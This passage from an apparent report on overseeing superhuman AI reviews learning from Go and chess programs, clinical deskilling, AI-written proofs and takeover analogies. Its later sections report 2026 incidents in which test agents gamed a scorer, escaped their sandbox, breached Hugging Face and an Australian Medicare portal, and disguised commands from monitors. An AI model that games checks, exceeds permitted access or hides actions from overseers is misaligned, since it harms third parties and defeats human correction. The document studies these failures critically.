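The study has two weaknesses. It used KataGo to score the professionals' play, so a higher score partly means that they now play more like KataGo, and it had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, such a sudden change after 66 years of flat scores is hard to explain without the programs. The professionals learned a great deal from programs that showed them good moves without explanations, although they didn't catch up with the programs.

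### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Researchers can also look for a program's ideas inside the program and try to teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with a program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Their method went roughly as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
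2. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity *z* along the line of play it chose with its activity along worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a simple pattern *v* that was at least as strong at every step of the chosen line, so that *v*·*z*(chosen) ≥ *v*·*z*(worse). They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
3. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker AI to improve. This removed 97.6 per cent of them.
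4. They removed another 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games.

About 17 of every thousand candidates would pass both filters. Schut and colleagues turned those that passed into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part. The grandmasters first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

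All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) after it. The weakest starter went from none out of 12 to five, and the strongest from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour slightly weakened the opposing king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". AlphaZero's idea was alien in the sense that people were unlikely to think of it, but an expert could follow it once he saw the analysis.

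The lesson on another concept, which involved gaining space on the board at the cost of material and the king's safety, was unsuccessful. A grandmaster who had found the right move before the lesson chose a different one afterwards. The preprint suggests that human players learn rules of thumb that nobody taught AlphaZero, such as getting the king to safety early, and that these rules limit which ideas they consider.

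Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded anything that another AI couldn't learn.

The final scores are less encouraging for oversight than for education. Some of the best players in the world learned from AlphaZero, but after a lesson they still disagreed with it more than half the time on these deliberately hard puzzles, so they could not have approved its moves one by one.

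### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

People can sometimes beat a superior machine by studying how it fails. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. KataGo still sometimes lost even when it could search up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

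KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a modified attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer added more examples, but another modified attacker beat the version from May 2024. The extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that worked, but it didn't remove the weakness, even though humans can handle the positions involved easily.

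This shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that no competent person would make. That may encourage people who want to keep some power over such a system, but it is a danger for anyone who relies on the system to run something important. The researchers also needed another AI and millions of games in which losing did no harm to find the weakness, and overseers of a superintelligence might have neither.

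### Losing skills to a machine

Go professionals study with a program but play without it, whereas doctors increasingly use AI while they work and may lose practice at working alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a relative fall of about a fifth.

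This was a before-and-after comparison in one country, without random assignment of patients or doctors, so the patients may have differed between the two periods or something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A doctor quoted in The Hospitalist said that his own rate could vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small dataset. That is a good point about a single doctor, since each of the 19 performed only about 34 of the later procedures, but it is weaker against the pooled figure, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 1.6 points to one of 10.5. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the patients were different.

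A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the months of AI use | After AI |
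|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher in the last stage, without AI, than in the first, but this doesn't show that they kept some of the gain, because the doctors with the lowest rates performed few procedures in the last stage. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the increase from the first stage to the last almost disappeared. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between those stages, five improved and two stayed the same.

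Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely, so the Norwegians might have recovered from a loss of attention that still affected the Polish doctors. The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is close to the Polish decline, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last stage.

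By contrast, a third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. It followed only six doctors. The effect of AI may depend on whether people use it to learn a skill or to avoid practising it.

A loss of skill would matter for oversight because doctors are supposed to notice what the AI misses. Hospitals could check for it cheaply by having doctors do some procedures without AI and publishing detection rates with and without it. Even if the decline in Poland was real, doing some procedures without AI might give doctors enough practice to prevent a similar decline.

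### Proofs that nobody has read yet

Mathematicians face a different problem because AI now produces claims faster than people can examine them. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the man who runs the website listing the problems replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

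OpenAI was better prepared in August 2026, when it announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also released formal proofs of all ten in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. None of the proofs contained the word "sorry", which marks a step in Lean that hasn't been proved yet.

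On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. These include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, said the papers included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group did not endorse them.

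OpenAI began correcting its AI-generated mathematics papers within a day of publishing them. It withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said about half the results had been published without full verification, Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Someone has to read the arguments for the rest, and OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such work is correct without experts.

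A specialist who needed two weeks to read each of the 372 groups would take more than 14 years to read them all. The model used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power per result, on average.

#### What a formal proof leaves to people

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or from results it has already checked. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether they were clever or honest. People can therefore rely on a theorem before anyone understands why it is true.

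However, Lean checks the formal statement, which may not match what people meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether an equation has any solutions, but the formal version accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so it is easy to prove that there are no solutions, but the proof reveals nothing about the original equation. Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. For example, natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them, and an ordinary-looking formula may mean something unexpected.

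Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. This usually takes much less time than reading the proof, and it requires the same kind of knowledge as asking the question. They also have to find out whether the result is interesting and whether it is new, which was the problem with GPT-5 and the Erdős problems.

A correct proof can also be nearly useless to readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use on other problems. Go professionals could learn from a program's moves because they could see them on the board,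 but mathematicians may learn nothing from a proof they can't understand.

Mathematicians disagree about how to respond. The Association for Human Mathematics wants them to stop working with OpenAI and called the release a "demonstration of power". OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on the results. It will also publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results it published in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said it would be wrong to list humans as authors of a proof that an AI had generated.

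Mathematics is about the easiest subject in which to adapt to a superior machine. A theorem has an exact statement, a mistaken proof rarely hurts anyone, and people can wait years before using a result. Few decisions in medicine or government have any of these advantages.

### Displaced species and conquered societies

None of these programs could take anything from the people they surpassed, but those who fear general AI often point to cases in which the stronger side did take from the weaker one.

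Humans have displaced many animals without hating them, as Russell's gorillas illustrate. Invasive species show how quickly this can happen. Brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and within a few decades they had wiped out most of its native forest birds. The birds had no defence because they had evolved without such a predator. AI, like an invasive species, could multiply faster than the residents can adjust. Software copies itself much faster than snakes breed, and people have no experience of a non-human rival that thinks.

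Unlike the birds, people can see danger coming and do something about it. On Guam, inspectors now use dogs to search outgoing cargo so that the snakes don't reach Hawaii. The bird comparison, like the gorilla one, leaves out people's influence over the AI they build. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what could happen if nobody took precautions, but it provides no evidence about how well precautions would work.

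Conquered societies are a closer comparison because the losing side could plan, negotiate and fight back. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men. Smallpox and a civil war had weakened the empire of millions, and many of its subjects were willing to help the Spaniards. Because so much authority depended on the emperor, Pizarro could issue orders through him. A small group with better weapons and coordination took over a much larger society partly by using its divisions and chain of command. An AI system could exploit the same weaknesses, especially if people had already put it in charge of communications or supplies.

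The Spanish conquest of the Incas is evidence about power more than about alien minds, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Incas. It suggests that people could lose control to an AI that wasn't much cleverer than they are, which makes the danger seem closer. But it also suggests that a clever AI would be much less dangerous without weapons, allies or positions of authority. Because people build AI, they may be able to design it so that it doesn't get these things, which the Incas couldn't do with the Spaniards.

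Some peoples adapted, such as the Mapuche in what is now Chile, who learned to fight on horseback and kept much of their land independent until the late nineteenth century. Like the Go professionals, they improved by copying a stronger opponent, in their case the Spaniards. They could do this because they had time and because a horse works equally well for either side. People could use AI to defend themselves against AI in much the same way, but they would need to be able to trust it not to side with their opponent, which the Mapuche didn't have to worry about with horses.

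The East India Company is a better comparison for an AI that people invite in. It began as an English trading company in 1600, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal from the Mughal emperor in 1765, and eventually ruled much of India. Local rulers had often found its money and soldiers useful, much as a chief executive may find an AI adviser useful, and by the time they wanted to be rid of it, it was too strong. Unlike an AI that ran its own security, however, the company depended on human soldiers, most of them Indian. Many of them rebelled in 1857, and although they lost, the British government took over the company's territories the following year.

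### Markets, states and bureaucracies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans offer a less frightening comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies, and are a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents.

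A market can coordinate people on a scale that no individual could. When frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises and people around the world buy less coffee, although most of them never hear about the frost. A tax office likewise sorts millions of different people into a few categories so that its officials can deal with people they have never met. People depend on modern economies and large states even though nobody fully understands them and either can ruin the people who depend on it.

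This comparison fits current AI well in two respects, since language models also condense what a great many people have written and lose details that may matter to someone. People have also learned to limit powers they don't understand. On 6 May 2010, the main American share index suddenly fell, was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. But in June they approved a rule that paused trading in a share if its price moved too far in five minutes, which worked without anyone having to know why the price was moving.

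Other protections, such as elections, independent courts and insurance for bank deposits, took much longer to develop. Most of them followed disasters. The United States insured deposits nationally only after thousands of banks had failed in the Great Depression. Anyone relying on this sort of adaptation for AI has to assume that its failures will also be survivable and leave time to learn from them.

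The biggest difference is that institutions need people to run them. A government that wants to arrest its critics needs police officers to make the arrests, clerks to keep the files and guards to lock the doors. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. On 9 November 1989, border officers in Berlin who had no clear orders opened the gates to a growing crowd, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year later. Officials also have families and neighbours, which gives them some reason to care what the institution does to other people.

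Replacing those officials with AI would remove this protection even if every system obeyed its owner, which is one route to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would also remove much of the delay that gives courts and newspapers time to react. A bureaucracy can be cold and hard to understand, but unlike an AI system, its best official can't be quickly copied in large numbers.

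Farrell and colleagues' view also fits some AI systems better than others. A model that summarises documents or answers questions resembles a library or a market in passing on what people know. A software agent that pursues a task for days, writes its own programs and works around obstacles is more like an employee. Unlike a market, it could have a plan and hide it from a regulator.

For now, AI companies depend on people much as other institutions do. They need engineers, chip factories, power stations and customers, all of which involve people who can say no. While that remains true, the history of markets and states is probably a better guide to living with AI than the history of Guam's birds or the Incas, but it becomes a worse guide as people hand more of these roles over to AI.

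## What oversight of deployed AI systems has achieved

Hospitals, welfare offices and software companies already use AI systems that a person is responsible for checking. These systems are much weaker than a superintelligence, but their use shows what laboratory experiments leave out, which is how people act when they are busy, nobody has planted an error for them to find, and the system has been right for days.

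### Checking a machine that is usually right

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The study shows how readily doctors defer to a program, but it can't be used to estimate how often this harms patients, because no hospital would keep a program that was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases.

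People also search less well when there is rarely anything to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner report that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. If a checker of AI decisions behaves the same way, the checker will miss 3.5 errors in every hundred decisions by a machine that errs half the time, and 0.3 by a machine that errs once in a hundred. The more accurate machine is still safer overall, even though its checker misses a larger share of its errors, but that is little reassurance if one of those rare errors could be a disaster.

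In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was meant to take over in an emergency was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed her distraction, but also Uber for supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency.

Human overseers sometimes catch a system's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a program gave each call a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong. The call workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They could talk to the caller and look up the family's records, so they had evidence that didn't come from the program.

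*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. Someone with a veto over a superhuman system might therefore make its ordinary decisions slightly worse, but the veto could still be worth having to block the rare decision that must not go ahead.

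### Green's argument against nominal overseers

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies allow a government to use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do the overseeing that the policies expect of them.
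3. The algorithm's flaws therefore remain.
4. The overseer's presence nevertheless makes the algorithm look acceptable, and gives officials and suppliers somebody else to blame when it fails.
5. Therefore, requiring an overseer can make matters worse by legitimising a system that nobody really checks.

Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. The hotline is an exception to his second step but doesn't count against his remedy, because the agency there could have produced such evidence. His argument also suggests caution about Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to make overseers aware of automation bias, because being aware of a bias may not be enough to resist it.

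### How much agent work people review

Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents all day. In a 2026 Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, almost all said they didn't fully trust AI-written code, but fewer than half said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it profits from this worry, and the developers may have misremembered their habits.

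Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage records from the company's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That could be better oversight, though the figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

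Oversight is easiest when failures are obvious and do little harm. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine in its office in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pushed for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer. Anthropic tried again with better models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own office improved a lot. The overseers had fixed the problems they knew about, but new customers found others when the same setup was tried at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

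### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it didn't intend to release, and it switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct internet access, and could fetch software only through a shared internal server. The agents used this server to leave each other messages and later to get out of the test environment, though OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them.

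| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The agents went on using the board into July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the shared server crashed, responders found an administrator-level takeover | Staff rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
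| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The alarm went off on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and people traced it to the right test but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand what the message board meant. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed.

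Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts its security alerts picked out the intrusion. According to Dubach, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had to use an open model on its own computers because commercial models refused to help with records that looked like an attack. It still didn't know whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies didn't work out that they were investigating the same incident until 20 July.

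OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked the company to get around that check, which, as far as the researchers know, did not exist.

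The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did limited harm. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. He also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Lack of malice would not usually rule out charges against a human intruder.

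People could stop the agents once they had decided to, but stopping all of them took a while. OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version still running. Hours after a security tool raised the alert on 19 July, agents had obtained credentials belonging to that tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to stop the tool from detecting them, but an intruder that wanted to avoid shutdown would have had good reason to try.

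OpenAI has since extended the automatic monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, and claims that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although it is easier to detect an incident once one knows what it looked like. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, and this change may matter more. It deals directly with the mistake of 27 June, but it will be hard to keep up if false alarms are common. A monitor that falsely flagged one run in 10,000 would produce five false alarms a day at a company with 50,000 daily runs, and staff might soon start dismissing alerts without investigating them.

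### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website in June, and OpenAI didn't notice for almost eight weeks. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. After the system blocked its request for certain data, the agent got into an old portal for Medicare statistics and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The government believes it didn't reach personal data.

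Nobody stopped the agent because nobody was watching for this kind of access. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the Australian government 30 days later, in an email to an address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's staff had used AI to write parts of the email, though people checked the final version. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that about 36 hours passed before anyone saw the email, and that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the subject didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

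More than half of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew, and better monitoring could shorten that part. The other 30 days came after OpenAI knew and had nothing to do with the agent's speed or intelligence. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models live during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. Reporting was much faster in that case, although an agent had again gained access.

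### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

In the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier, faulty equipment let models that were supposed to attack only simulated targets reach real ones. On 30 July the company disclosed that models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. The earliest breach therefore took about three months or more to become public. The people running the tests could act, but they presumably believed that the simulation was closed and so, like Wiener's patient, couldn't sense that anything was wrong.

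According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same parliamentary committee that the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack on Hugging Face and found no similar cases on Australian sites. No team of people could have read that many records, so the finding depends on how well the automated search worked.

### Pauses and a shelved release

Both companies also chose to stop some work. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported halting outside cyber tests and pausing its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI also restored limits it had relaxed and began enforcing others. It cut its research systems' internet connections and removed the shared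 server the agents had used.

The new limits didn't hold completely. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This time the company reacted within days instead of weeks, and before anyone outside had reported harm.

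Oversight probably worked best in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests found that it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it had permission to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company found the fault before the public had the model, and shelving the release must have cost it money. This is the kind of voluntary slowdown that Pachocki hopes for. It was comparatively easy because no hospital or bank yet depended on the model, and OpenAI can still decide to resume the release.

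### New rules since October

The Medicare case has led to plans for compulsory reporting. Until now, AI companies have decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. In November 2026, Australia's government accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, which made more than 15. Companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. A new regulator will independently assess models and be able to impose penalties, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report.

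The announcement doesn't set deadlines or penalties or, most importantly, define when a model is out of control. An agent that tries to enter a restricted system and gives up may be a useful warning or one of thousands of harmless failures every day. If companies have to report every such attempt, the regulator will have the same trouble as anyone else checking for rare errors. If they report only successful intrusions, the regulator will learn nothing from events like those of 27 June. Existing laws may not fill the gap. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that many agents don't count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release.

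### What the incidents say about alien minds

Much of what went wrong in 2026 was ordinary carelessness. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials that let them leave each other messages, and tasks they probably couldn't complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by forbidden means. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws lessons that security engineers have taught for years, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each account can do. According to the article, only the speed and autonomy are new.

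The agents also found weaknesses that nobody had known about, including new ones after OpenAI's repairs, so carelessness doesn't explain everything. A careful company would have made their work much harder but might not have stopped them. The number of agents also mattered, because agents shared discoveries and risked their own tasks to get information for the group.

The agents' motives were easy to understand. Students also cheat when they think an exam is impossible, and these agents wrote about deceiving the scorer in their reasoning. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An overseer who read the agents' reasoning as they wrote it would have known what was happening. OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on internal coding and had done much less of it in research tests. These cases are therefore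 weak evidence that people can't understand AI systems and much better evidence that people can fail to monitor them.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack because the company was good at detecting intruders, and about the Medicare case because OpenAI went back through old records. An intrusion that left few traces on a small firm's website might never be reported. Successes are missing too, since an agent that is denied access and asks for permission doesn't make the news. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were less than a hundredth as likely to attack outside systems in this test when they had the instructions and software used in customers' versions. This suggests that the products are much safer than the agents tested in July. But a hundredth of 700 agents is seven, and one agent was enough to find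 the passwords that many of the others used.

The best independent account also has limits. Wijk and colleagues were free to draw their own conclusions, but OpenAI could remove confidential information, and their review did not cover its plans for preventing another incident. They also had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, they found that an agent had disguised what it was doing, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that no such attempt it observed altered the logs its own monitors see. Both statements may be true if the agents disguised their commands without changing the underlying logs, but anyone relying on transcripts needs to know which record they are reading.

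Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The cyber tests at OpenAI had resumed three days after the July crash.
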